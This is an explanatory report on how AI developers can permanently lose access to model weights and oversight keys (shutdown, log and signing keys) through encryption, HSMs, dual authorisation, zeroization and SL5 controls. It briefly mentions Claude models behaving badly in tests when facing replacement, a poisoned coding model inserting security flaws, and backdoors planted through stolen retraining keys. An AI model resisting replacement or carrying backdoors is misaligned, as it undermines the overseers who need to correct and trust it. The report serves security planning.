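# Irrecoverable lockout: losing access to AI model weights and oversight keys through the controls meant to protect them

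## Keys, model weights and the difference between theft and loss

Suppose an AI developer keeps a model's weights in encrypted files on working disks. The only decryption key was stored on a device that has since failed, so nobody can read the files.

Irrecoverable lockout occurs when people permanently lose access to something they are entitled to. In AI development, the term applies to model weights and to oversight keys, the secrets people need to supervise a model. Developers protect both against theft, mainly with encryption and tight limits on who may use a key, but these protections also create new ways for the rightful owner to lose access.

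### How a small key comes to control a large model

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes them as massive matrices that developers tend to store in data centres. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, and Thiergart notes that a thief can also remove its safety training. The US National Security Agency (NSA), writing with six partner agencies in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), calls weights a particularly critical component to protect because they represent the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into them. Losing them is serious for the same reason. The developer could train again at roughly the original cost, but would generally get different weights and have to test the new model's behaviour afresh.

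Encryption at rest means encrypting data stored on a disk or in a backup. A cipher uses a key to turn the data into output that looks random, and the owner can reverse the process with the same key. The most common cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose keys are usually 128 or 256 bits long. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about as much as a short line of text.

Large operators rarely rely on one key for everything. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the technique they use. The owner's software generates a data key, encrypts the file with it, and sends the data key to a central key service. The service encrypts ("wraps") the data key under a wrapping key and returns the wrapped data key, which the software stores near the encrypted file. To read the file later, the software sends the wrapped data key back to the service, gets the plain data key in return and decrypts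 the file. The wrapping key never leaves the service. The software handles the bulky data itself, since Google's service accepts at most 64 kibibytes at a time.

Google Cloud splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypts each chunk with its own data key. At one gigabyte per chunk, two terabytes of weights would need 2,000 data keys. Those keys total 64 kilobytes, and a single 32-byte wrapping key can encrypt them all. If the wrapping key is lost, neither the data keys nor the weights can be decrypted.

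In Google's hierarchy, a master key wraps all the wrapping keys in the central key store, and a root key wraps the master key. The root key exists only in the working memory of a limited number of specially secured machines and in backups on hardware devices, which are kept in safes that only a few employees can open. Google uses few wrapping keys and many data keys because a small central store is easier to manage and audit. But losing a key does more damage the higher it is in the hierarchy. Losing a data key makes one chunk of data unreadable, while losing the root key and all its backups would make everything beneath it unreadable.

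### Why nobody can search for a lost key

Trying every possibility is not a practical way to recover a lost key. A 128-bit key is one of 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would have to try half of them on average, which would take about 5.4 trillion years, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A 256-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ times as long, or around 10⁵¹ years.

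The calculation assumes that a good random number generator produced the key and that all of it is lost. If only five bytes are missing, recovering them takes at most about 10¹² attempts, which is quite feasible. A key derived from a weak password may also be guessable, but then a thief can guess it too.

If the cipher has no exploitable flaw, the owner can only try every possible key, and Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026) reports no known practical break of AES-128. Quantum computers would help only a little. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, in principle reduces the number of steps to roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, but each step takes a lot of computation and the steps must run largely one after another. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 this way would take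 about 4 × 10²³ times as much work as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which a large quantum computer could realistically do.

AI has made some progress against AES, but not enough to help an owner who is locked out. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had autonomously discovered a new attack on a reduced version of AES-128, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds in which the full cipher scrambles data. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) judges that the attack poses no threat to AES and suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

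In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Those are public-key methods, which developers use for signatures and sometimes for wrapping other keys, whereas AES is a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. An owner who has lost access to a data key wrapped with RSA might therefore recover it some day, but so might anyone else who learned the method, and it would be unwise to rely on such a weakness for recovery. Both companies now intend to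 move their systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, which means replacing many keys quickly and risking the loss of a key if a replacement is botched.

### Hardware security modules, signing keys and oversight keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. A program sends it data, and it returns the decrypted or signed result. The NSA advises organisations to encrypt weights, outputs and logs, and to keep the encryption keys in an HSM. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a system in which nobody can export or view a decrypted key through any interface, and no employee has access to a customer's unencrypted key.

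This protects very well against a dishonest employee, but it also means that no employee can keep a private copy that might later restore access. Recovery has to come from a backup that the designers planned in advance. Google keeps its customers' HSM keys in encrypted form in a separate, backed-up database, so a key can outlive the machine that uses it, as long as the keys higher in the hierarchy survive. A developer with one HSM and no such arrangement loses the key if the device breaks or erases its contents on detecting tampering.

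Some important keys sign files rather than decrypt them. A signing key is the private half of a key pair. Its holder uses it to sign a file, and anyone with the public half can check that the file came from the holder and has not changed since. Servers can use this check to refuse software without a valid signature.

Losing a signing key, unlike losing a decryption key, does not make any data unreadable. Old signatures remain valid, but the owner can no longer approve anything new. If an administrator can configure the machines that check signatures to trust a new public key, the owner can create a new key pair and resume signing. But if the manufacturer fixed the old public key permanently in the hardware, as sometimes happens with a root key (the key that a device trusts before any other), it cannot be replaced.

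An oversight key is a secret that someone needs in order to supervise a model: to approve its code, read its logs, change it, or stop or restart it. Such keys are already in ordinary use, mostly in systems that nobody designed with AI in mind:

- **Code approval.** NSA recommends digital signatures for confirming where models and code came from. Google enforces a related rule in its data centres, where a system named Binary Authorization for Borg admits only software that Google has built, tested and reviewed in a verifiable way.
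- **Log decryption.** The MarkLogic database, made by the company Progress, has separate wrapping keys for data, configuration files and logs. An operator who lost only the log key would still have a working database, but could no longer read the encrypted record of what it had done.
- **Administrator credentials.** NSA advises that administrators log in with more than one factor and from dedicated workstations, and that access to weights require two people.

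Licence keys for AI chips are so far only a proposal. A chip would run at full capacity only while it held a current licence signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. If the signer lost its signing key, it could not renew licences, and the chips would slow or stop as their licences expired. Predictions of how these keys would fail have to rely on analogy with keys already in use.

### The four states of a key

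Research on cryptocurrency offers more precise terms than "compromised" and "lost". *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) classifies each key by whether its owner can use it and whether an attacker can. This gives four states, shown here for a key that decrypts model weights.

| Eyal's name | Owner can use the key | Attacker can use the key | Result, if both have the encrypted files |
|---|---|---|---|
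| Safe | Yes | No | Only the developer can run the model |
| Leak | Yes | Yes | Both can run it |
| Loss | No | No | Nobody can run it |
| Theft | No | Yes | Only the attacker can run it |

The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *A Taxonomy of Access Control* that the scheme fits any key or account, not only those used for cryptocurrency. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, extend it to passwords, fingerprints and physical objects such as phones.

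In everyday usage, "key theft" covers both "leak" and "theft" in the table, because in both cases someone not entitled to the key can use it. Key loss, meaning that no rightful holder can use the key any more, likewise covers both "loss" and "theft". A burglar who takes the only copy of a key causes both a theft and a loss. A security team that concentrates on the intruder may be slow to notice that the company can no longer decrypt its own files.

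### Why confidentiality and availability pull apart

Measures that improve a key's confidentiality, meaning that outsiders cannot use it, often reduce its availability to its owner, and vice versa. Eyal gives the example of encrypting a stored key or putting a PIN on a signing device. Either step makes an attacker less likely to get in but the owner more likely to be locked out, because the owner can forget the password or PIN.

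Keeping a second copy of a key makes loss less likely but leakage more likely. Suppose a key has a 2% chance of being in the "loss" state and a 2% chance of "leak", for a total risk of 4%. Now suppose the owner keeps two copies with those same odds, either of which is enough to decrypt, and that their faults are independent, as Eyal's model assumes. The chance of losing both falls to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one leaks rises to 3.96%, so the total is still 4%. If each copy also has a 1% chance of "theft", the total is 5% with one copy and 5.95% with two. This agrees with Eyal's finding that an owner with two keys is sometimes better off ignoring one of them. Splitting a key into shares among several holders is one of several better arrangements, but these need more than two keys before they clearly help in cases like this one.

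Eyal's measure counts every failure equally. That is reasonable for cryptocurrency, where the owner stands to lose the money whether the key is lost or leaked, but less convincing for AI. A developer whose model weights leak can still run and study the model, even though a dangerous copy may be at large, whereas losing the weights may leave no model at all. For an oversight key, an attacker being able to stop the model is a very different problem from a supervisor being unable to. A developer has to decide how bad each failure would be before using the percentages to choose how many copies to keep.

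Sometimes the owner wants the data to be unreadable. Overwriting two terabytes of weights on every disk and backup is slow, and it is easy to miss a copy. Destroying the 32-byte wrapping key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. This technique is called cryptographic erasure, and Microsoft lists it among secure ways of deleting AI data. The NSA tells organisations to plan to irretrievably delete models and cryptographic keys once a process that exposed them has finished.

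Cryptographic erasure works because encrypted files cannot be read without the key, which is also why accidental key loss is so serious. The files look the same afterwards in both cases. NSA recommends backup storage whose contents nobody can alter, which protects well against sabotage of the files, but an owner without the key cannot use even a perfect copy of an encrypted file.

### Outage or lockout

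A key can be unavailable without being lost. In Google's system, each key server must fetch a master key from a central store when it starts up, so a server that cannot reach the store has an outage until the connection returns. A worse failure would occur if all the machines holding the root key in one region restarted together, because this would wipe the key from their memory. Google keeps hardware backups in safes for this event, so it would still be an outage, though perhaps a long one. If the key were gone from every region and the backups had also failed, the lockout would be irrecoverable.

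Theft differs from loss in whether a rightful holder can still reach a usable copy of the key or the decrypted data. Unlike files that exist only in storage, the weights of a running model are also held decrypted in the server's memory, so engineers who learn of a key loss in time may be able to save them again under a new key. Restarting that server, the natural response to many faults, would destroy the last readable copy.

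A key that only an attacker has still exists, so the police might seize it or the owner might buy it back, but nobody could sensibly plan on either. For a time, the people involved also do not know which kind of failure they face, because a missing key holder may turn up or a colleague may remember an old backup. A lockout may become certain only once every search for another copy has failed.

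## Listing the keys and working out what each loss would cost

A developer cannot plan for losing a key it has not listed. The PKI Consortium's *Key management* recommends that any organisation running its own cryptography keep an inventory of each key's purpose, location, backup and recovery method, number of shares, responsible person and intended lifetime. Each entry should also include a check value, a short number computed from the key that lets staff confirm a backup holds the right key without exposing it. A separate list records the serial numbers, software versions and security certificate expiry dates of the devices that hold keys.

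This advice is general, and an AI developer would benefit from adding two columns to its list of keys. The first would list everything that becomes unreadable or impossible without the key, including other keys. The second would show how long the developer could manage without the key.

Whether a developer can replace a lost key depends mostly on whether it was used to approve future actions or to decrypt existing files. A new key can replace one that approves actions, provided the machines accept it. Existing files can be decrypted only with the same key, so the developer has to restore it from a copy. Without a copy, the developer must rebuild whatever the key protected, which is not always possible.

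### Keys that approve code, chips and decisions

Developers want only approved software to run near their weights. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic described allowing only trusted software on every staff device and requiring a record of where each software package came from. Someone who steals a code-signing key can pass off malicious code as approved, and that code might copy the weights or alter the model.

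*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that shows how expensive such tampering could be. Researchers discover that a widely used coding model has been inserting security flaws for nine months. Companies and government agencies then have to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code. The attackers poison training data rather than steal a signing key, but a stolen key would raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. The developer would have to recheck everything signed after the theft, possibly without knowing when the theft happened.

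Losing a code-signing key is usually much less serious. Approved software keeps running, though security fixes have to wait for a new key.

Getting the machines to trust that new key can be the difficult part. If they accept a change only when the lost key has signed it, the developer may have to reinstall every machine by hand, or replace the machines if the key is fixed in the hardware. The developer can avoid this by setting up the machines to trust two public keys from the start and keeping one of the matching private keys offline as a spare, though it then has one more key to guard.

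Accelerators, the chips that train and run models, can have their own identity keys. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs a report on the software it is running, and a key server checks this report before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. A thief who extracts a chip's private key could forge reports and, if there were no other checks, obtain the weight key on an ordinary computer.

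If a chip loses its identity key, the developer normally needs only a new chip. But some designs encrypt a weight key so that only one device can decrypt it. If the weight key exists nowhere else and that device fails, the developer loses the model. The inventory therefore needs to show which keys depend on which.

Other keys authorise people's decisions to deploy, retrain or shut down a model. A thief could use the deployment key to put an untested model into service, the retraining key to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), or the shutdown key to cut off everyone who relies on the model.

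A developer that loses one of these keys can usually register another, so the damage depends on what happens in the meantime. Delaying a release by a week does little harm, but being unable for a week to correct a misbehaving model, or to stop it by the normal route, could do a lot.

### What it costs to train a model again

A developer that loses its only key to a model's weights faces at least the cost of another training run. Developers rarely publish this figure, so most estimates come from outsiders. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run recorded in the research group Epoch AI's database. The estimates include energy and a share of the hardware's cost. As of July 2026, the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

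That is probably too low for the largest current runs. Poleg notes that the database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may lack the most expensive recent ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown more than sixtyfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, from tens of millions of dollars to a billion or more for the largest runs. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. A reasonable range for a leading model today is therefore a few hundred million to a few billion dollars.

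Company accounts are another way to estimate the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate the runs that produced released models from the experiments, data generation and unreleased models that came before them.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
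| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These sums cover all the models in each company's sample, so a single model would cost less. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, a figure Epoch AI treats as its spending on research and development compute. If final training runs made up a similar share of spending at Anthropic as at the companies in the table, they cost between roughly $400 million and $930 million.

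Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That total includes the cost of running models for customers, so it isn't a direct estimate of what a training run costs.

Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor who learns what worked for a leading company could match its results for a fraction of the cost. A developer that has lost its own weights already knows what worked, so it has to repeat the final training run but not the research, as long as it can still read its training code, data and settings.

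If the same wrapping key protected both the weights and the instructions for making them, the loss could rise, on OpenAI's 2024 figures, from at most half a billion dollars towards five billion, though some of the research would survive in published papers and employees' memories. Using a separate wrapping key for each is a cheap precaution.

Retraining also takes time, typically weeks or months, and occupies chips that the developer wanted for its next model. The cost of retraining falls as a model ages. Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, repeating a $100 million run two years later would cost about $45 million.

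### Why retraining produces a different model

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in shuffled order. A developer can record and repeat these random choices, but small differences still arise because computers round their results and a large group of chips does not always add numbers in the same order. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

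Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences can grow over a long run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, adds to the problem because once two versions of a model answer differently, they also learn from different examples. A developer could make training exactly repeatable, but the training would be somewhat slower and would need compatible hardware, the same software and a complete record of the original run.

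A second training run with the same recipe would probably produce a model that scores about as well on standard tests. It is harder to be confident that the new model's rare behaviour, which matters most for safety, would match the original's. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls each of the company's models "unique in its character and capabilities", but those models were built differently, so this is weak evidence of how much two runs of one recipe would differ.

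A developer that retrained a model after losing its weights could not assume that the old safety results applied to the new weights. Anthropic, for example, has committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5. After losing and retraining such a model, it would need to repeat the tests behind the report. If the lost model had caused an accident, investigators could not establish what went wrong by examining its replacement.

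### What Anthropic has promised about old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic's reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It added, more speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

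The promise was still in place in late November 2026, although the wording on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page is looser. There the company says it has "committed to long-term preservation of model weights" and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. The page doesn't specify which models this covers or the minimum period, but it refers readers to the 2025 commitment for details, so it looks like a summary of that commitment rather than a weakening of it.

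The commitment now covers a growing archive. Anthropic retired six models between February and August 2026, including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 3, retired in January, is still available to paying users, so Anthropic has regular evidence that it can still read those weights. It has no such everyday check on models that sit unused in storage.

Anthropic does not mention decryption keys in its commitment to preserve the weights of retired models. If it kept every file but lost the key, it could not decrypt the weights. The inventory entry for a retired model therefore has to include every key above it in the hierarchy, and Anthropic has to keep those keys for as long as it has promised to keep the weights.

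The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise ends with the company, and suggests that Anthropic commit to having others take over the weights if it closes. Whoever took over would need the decryption keys as well as the disks. A developer that publishes its weights largely avoids this problem, because anyone who downloaded them has a readable copy, but it gives up control over who runs the model.

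### Logs and evaluation records

A key that encrypts logs protects evidence of what a model and its operators did. A thief who has both the key and the log files can read users' conversations and learn what the security team watches for. If the logging system doesn't sign entries separately, the thief may also be able to write false entries that look genuine.

When a developer loses a log key, it can start using a new one the same day, but the new key cannot decrypt the old entries. The developer can replace some evaluation records by running the tests again if it still has the weights, though the model may not give exactly the same answers. The developer cannot repeat past conversations with users or the actions an AI agent took in a live system. To recover those records, it needs a surviving copy of the key or of the decrypted log.

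Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging, but an encrypted log, like an encrypted backup, is useless without its key even if no one can alter it. Someone could hide misconduct by destroying the key and leaving every entry in place, so the people whose work appears in a log should not be able to destroy its key on their own.

Sometimes the developer does not hold the records. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers can now keep their prompts and the models' responses on their own servers. If a customer encrypts those records and loses the key, Anthropic may have no copy. An inventory should therefore include important records encrypted with someone else's key.

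Banerjee and Aarne also argue that market incentives already protect availability well, because outages cost companies revenue and customers. That is convincing for a model in daily use, but a retired model or a two-year-old log earns little or nothing, so a company could lose the key to either without any customer complaining. The loss might go unnoticed until a researcher or an investigator asked for the files.

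### Keys that should be easy to destroy

Some keys should be quick to destroy, most clearly those that protect only one of several copies. Suppose a developer runs a model in ten data centres and encrypts each copy of the weights under its own key. If intruders break into one building, staff there can erase the local key and shut down the servers, and nine copies remain. These steps would not stop a thief who had already copied the decrypted weights. Erasing the archive's only key just as quickly would be reckless, because nobody could then decrypt the archive.

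Keys to personal data should be easy to destroy if the developer has promised to delete the data by a certain date. A separate key for each customer and month would let the developer erase one batch without affecting the rest. Evidence that investigators may need should be encrypted under a different key with a later deletion date. An accelerator's identity key should also be easy to destroy when the chip leaves service, because its owner no longer needs it but an impostor could still use it.

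The hardest case is a model that its developer considers too dangerous to keep. Anthropic's commitment not to destroy models covers those it has released or used widely inside the company, but not those that never got past early testing. If a dangerous model isn't covered, destroying its key might be the safest choice, but it would be irreversible. A developer should decide in advance who may make that choice, and never put files it must keep under the same wrapping key as files it may need to erase.

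For a frontier developer, the inventory comes out roughly as follows.

| Key | Cost of theft | Cost of loss | Remedy for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decryption | Others with the files can run the model | A training run, at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the original model | Restore from a copy; failing that, retrain and retest |
| Code signing | Malicious code passes as approved | No new software or fixes for a time | Replace, if machines can be made to trust a new key |
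| Accelerator identity | An impostor may obtain weight keys | One chip, unless the only copy of a weight key depends on it | Replace the chip |
| Logs and evaluation records | Exposure of private records, perhaps forged entries | Evidence | Restore from a copy; rerun evaluations if the weights survive |
| Deployment approval | An untested model goes into service | Delayed releases | Replace |
| Retraining approval | Hidden changes to the model | Faults remain uncorrected for a time | Replace |
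| Shutdown | An attacker can cut off the service | No normal way to stop the model for a time | Replace, and have another way to stop it meanwhile |

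## How protections against theft can destroy access

Most controls against theft make weights and keys harder to reach, and an owner who has lost their usual access faces the same obstacles as a thief. Sometimes the owner only has to wait for a colleague to return or a device to restart. In other cases, the control destroys the last usable copy of a key. The outcome can depend on details that a written requirement doesn't specify.

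### Security levels and the SL5 standard

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels for protecting weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
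| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

To prevent theft, RAND advised developers to gather all copies of their weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems and to cut the number of people with access. Having fewer copies also makes it easier for the owner to lose them all.

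In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned the highest level into draft requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and years to spend. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing list of controls. That list is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

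In the first version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart and colleagues name availability as a security objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. However, this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chip features and staff vetting. It includes none of NIST's contingency planning controls, which deal with backups and recovery. The task force leaves those to other frameworks, chiefly the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, and intends to map the connections in later versions. The web edition, last updated on June 4, is still version 0.1 and still has 43 controls in ten families, so contingency planning does not seem to have been added.

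Planning for theft before recovery is defensible, because a developer can buy backup disks later but cannot add a tamper sensor to a chip it already owns. The risk is that developers design their buildings, chips and staffing around theft, and then have to fit a recovery plan within the constraints those choices impose.

The underlying NIST controls address recovery in fairly general terms. Control CP-9 requires an organisation to back up its users' data, system data and documentation as often as it decides is necessary, and to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the backups. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* sets out which of these controls apply to Class B, C and D cloud services used by the US government. Only Class D, the most demanding, requires providers to test their backups by restoring a sample. Classes C and D require cryptographic protection for backups,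 so in practice losing the key usually means losing the backup.

Another NIST control, SC-12(1), addresses lost keys directly, requiring organisations to keep information available when "users" lose their cryptographic keys. It is in NIST's high-security baseline, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-12(1) Availability*. NIST says escrow is a common way to meet the requirement and gives a forgotten passphrase as an example of a lost key.

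That example fits an employee whose employer holds a spare key. It fits less well when the employer's own HSM fails, because nobody else holds a spare unless someone arranged for it. A developer could escrow every employee's passphrase, believe it had met SC-12(1), and still keep the key to its most valuable model in a single device. Developers working towards SL5 should read "users" to include the company itself.

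### Requiring two people

Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action before it happens. It stops one bribed, coerced or careless employee from copying the weights. It can also protect availability. NIST's design principles call for several parties to consent to critical operations, so that no single accident or deception can cause irreversible damage. However, none of FedRAMP's three classes includes NIST's optional control requiring two people to approve the deletion of backups.

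Control AC-3(2) in the SL5 standard calls for dual authorisation, especially for operations involving protected models or the keys that guard them. Thiergart and colleagues allow developers to enforce it through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". Both satisfy the control, but the consequences are very different if one of the two people disappears.

In an approval workflow, an HSM or key service holds the whole key, and software releases it for use after two people approve. If one of them leaves, the owner can't use the key until an administrator appoints a replacement.

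With split knowledge, nobody holds the whole key. In the simplest version, one person gets a random string as long as the key. The other gets a string made by comparing the random string with the key bit by bit, with a 0 where the two bits match and a 1 where they differ. If the key is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the second person's share is 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives 1011 again.

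When a key is split into two shares that are both needed to rebuild it, one share alone gives no information about the key, because every possible key is consistent with some value of the other share. This protects the key from a thief who has only one share, but it also locks the owner out permanently if either share is lost and has no copy. Schemes with spare shares reduce this risk, but they also give thieves more combinations of shares that would rebuild the key.

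An attacker who controls the administrator can exploit the workflow by appointing two accomplices. A careful developer would require two people for that appointment as well, but would then have to decide what happens when one of them is missing. The chain of approvals has to end in something other than another approval, such as a sealed copy of a key in a safe.

Anthropic adopted two-party authorisation for access to model weights in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's scheme, which is separate from RAND's. The company aimed its security measures mainly at sophisticated criminals and similar attackers, not the best-resourced states. The term "authorisation" suggests an approval workflow more than a split key. If that is right, an absent approver would delay access but not end it.

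Delay can still be dangerous. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response, and an order to stop a misbehaving model could be such a case. Thiergart and colleagues also require at least one "custodian", from the most heavily vetted of five tiers of staff, to take part in every operation on the weights, so the pool of people who can help in an emergency is deliberately small.

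### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

Control SC-28(3) of the SL5 standard requires every accelerator that handles protected weights to keep its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read. An intruder who takes complete control of the server still cannot extract the keys.

A key that exists only in that component is lost if the chip fails. After a key loss, the SL5 design would also prevent engineers from saving a running model by copying its decrypted weights out of the server's memory.

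The accelerator receives the weights encrypted, decrypts them internally, and encrypts any data again before the host can see it. An engineer with full administrator rights on the server would find only encrypted data, as an intruder would.

A program running on the accelerator could still export the weights under a new key. But the standard allows only tested and signed code inside a weight enclave, the isolated network that holds protected models, and it bans interactive coding there. The developer would therefore have to write, test and sign the rescue program before the emergency.

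Such a program would attract thieves, so it would need strict limits. One option is to build a single public key into the program and keep the matching private key offline in another building. The program could then encrypt the weights only for the holders of that private key, so a thief who ran it would get a file they could not read. The developer would still have to protect the offline key from theft and loss, but would rarely need to use it.

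Developers also depend on the accelerator manufacturer's signing key, which they don't control. Accelerators under the standard accept only firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that the manufacturer has signed, and they check the signature against keys embedded during manufacturing. This prevents an intruder from replacing the code that enforces every other protection. If the manufacturer lost its signing key and had provided no spare, existing chips could never receive a firmware fix, so a developer should ask about the manufacturer's key backups before buying.

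### Devices that erase their own keys

A device zeroizes when it deliberately erases its keys, often because its sensors have detected possible tampering. In one common HSM design, the keys are stored in memory that needs constant power, and sensors detect an opened case, an abnormal temperature or an odd voltage. When a sensor trips, the device overwrites the memory or cuts its power. It can't wait for a person to confirm, because a thief who has the device could block the request.

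Thiergart and colleagues' control SR-9 requires accelerators to have tamper protection wherever confidential data exists unencrypted. The response to tampering "may include zeroization of sensitive data", depending on the developer's assessment of the threat. Erasing working keys in this way is sensible if copies exist elsewhere. If a developer enabled the same response on the only device holding a root key, a false alarm from the tamper sensor could permanently destroy that key.

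Tamper sensors can trigger falsely. A technician moving a rack may shake it as much as a burglar would, and a failing power supply can look like a voltage attack. Suppose each device has a 0.5% chance per year of erasing itself by mistake. A developer with 1,000 accelerators would expect about five erasures a year, which is a maintenance cost. But if the developer kept its only weight key in one HSM, it would have a 0.5% chance of permanently losing that key each year, or about 5% over a decade.

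A second HSM with a copy of the key would reduce the annual chance of losing both to 0.0025% if their faults were independent. Two devices in the same rack are not independent, because one power fault could disable both. Common-cause failures like this, in which one event disables several copies, can make the real risk far higher than 0.0025%.

Zeroization also helps an attacker who wants to destroy a model rather than steal it, because the attacker can trigger the erasure just by setting off the tamper sensors. Thiergart and colleagues point out that hostile states have reasons to stop rivals from acquiring advanced AI as well as to acquire it themselves.

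NIST's control SC-24 requires organisations to decide in advance what state a component should enter when it fails and what information it should preserve. If a device holds the only copy of a key, its designers might have it shut down and refuse all requests until several people unlock it. This protects the key less well than erasure does against an expert with laboratory equipment. It is usually better to let the device erase its key and make sure that it never holds the only copy.

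### Limits on wrong PIN entries

Devices that store keys often ask the user for a PIN, which is short enough to guess. A six-digit PIN has a million possibilities, and a machine trying one per second would exhaust them in under twelve days. Designers therefore limit the number of attempts. With a limit of ten, a thief guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

The SL5 standard has no control for limits on PIN attempts, so developers have to choose their own or accept the manufacturer's. It matters most whether the device delays further attempts or erases or permanently blocks the key. An owner who forgets the PIN can keep trying after a delay and has only an outage until they remember it, but once the key is erased or permanently blocked, remembering the PIN does not restore access.

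An owner who remembers four digits of a six-digit PIN and their positions has 100 possibilities left, so ten attempts give a 10% chance of getting in. With an hour's delay after each mistake instead, the owner could try all 100 in just over four days. A thief who knew nothing about the PIN would need more than a century to try every PIN at that rate, but a thief who had watched the owner type four of the digits would need no longer than the owner.

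After three wrong PINs, a mobile phone SIM card blocks normal use, but a longer unblocking code can reset the PIN. After ten wrong entries of the unblocking code, the card permanently stops working. A developer can use a similar arrangement for key devices, provided that it stores the unblocking code somewhere other than with the person who uses the PIN.

PIN limits also let anyone who can reach a device destroy its contents by repeatedly entering wrong PINs. A locked room reduces this risk, and so does a second device with its own PIN. Scripts that log in automatically are especially risky, because if someone changes the PIN but forgets to update the script, the script can use up every attempt within seconds, before anyone notices.

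### Few copies in isolated sites

The SL5 standard requires each weight enclave to be in a single physical facility. A developer may build several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. This limits how far an intruder can spread from one site. However, a developer with only one enclave also complies, and a fire there could destroy every copy of the weights and the HSMs holding their keys.

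NIST's contingency controls partly fill this gap. For FedRAMP's Classes C and D, CP-6 requires an alternate storage site, far enough from the main one that the same threats are less likely to hit both. But the alternate site must also have controls equivalent to the main site's. For a developer at SL5, this could mean a second building with shielded walls, interlocking doors and its own heavily vetted staff. Stronger security at the main site therefore makes the second site more expensive and more tempting to postpone.

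Limits on outbound data cause a different problem. The weights are usually much larger than anything a model needs to send out, so a cap on the data rate can allow ordinary use while making theft impractically slow. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls in 2025 included limits on outbound bandwidth and monitoring that could block suspicious transfers.

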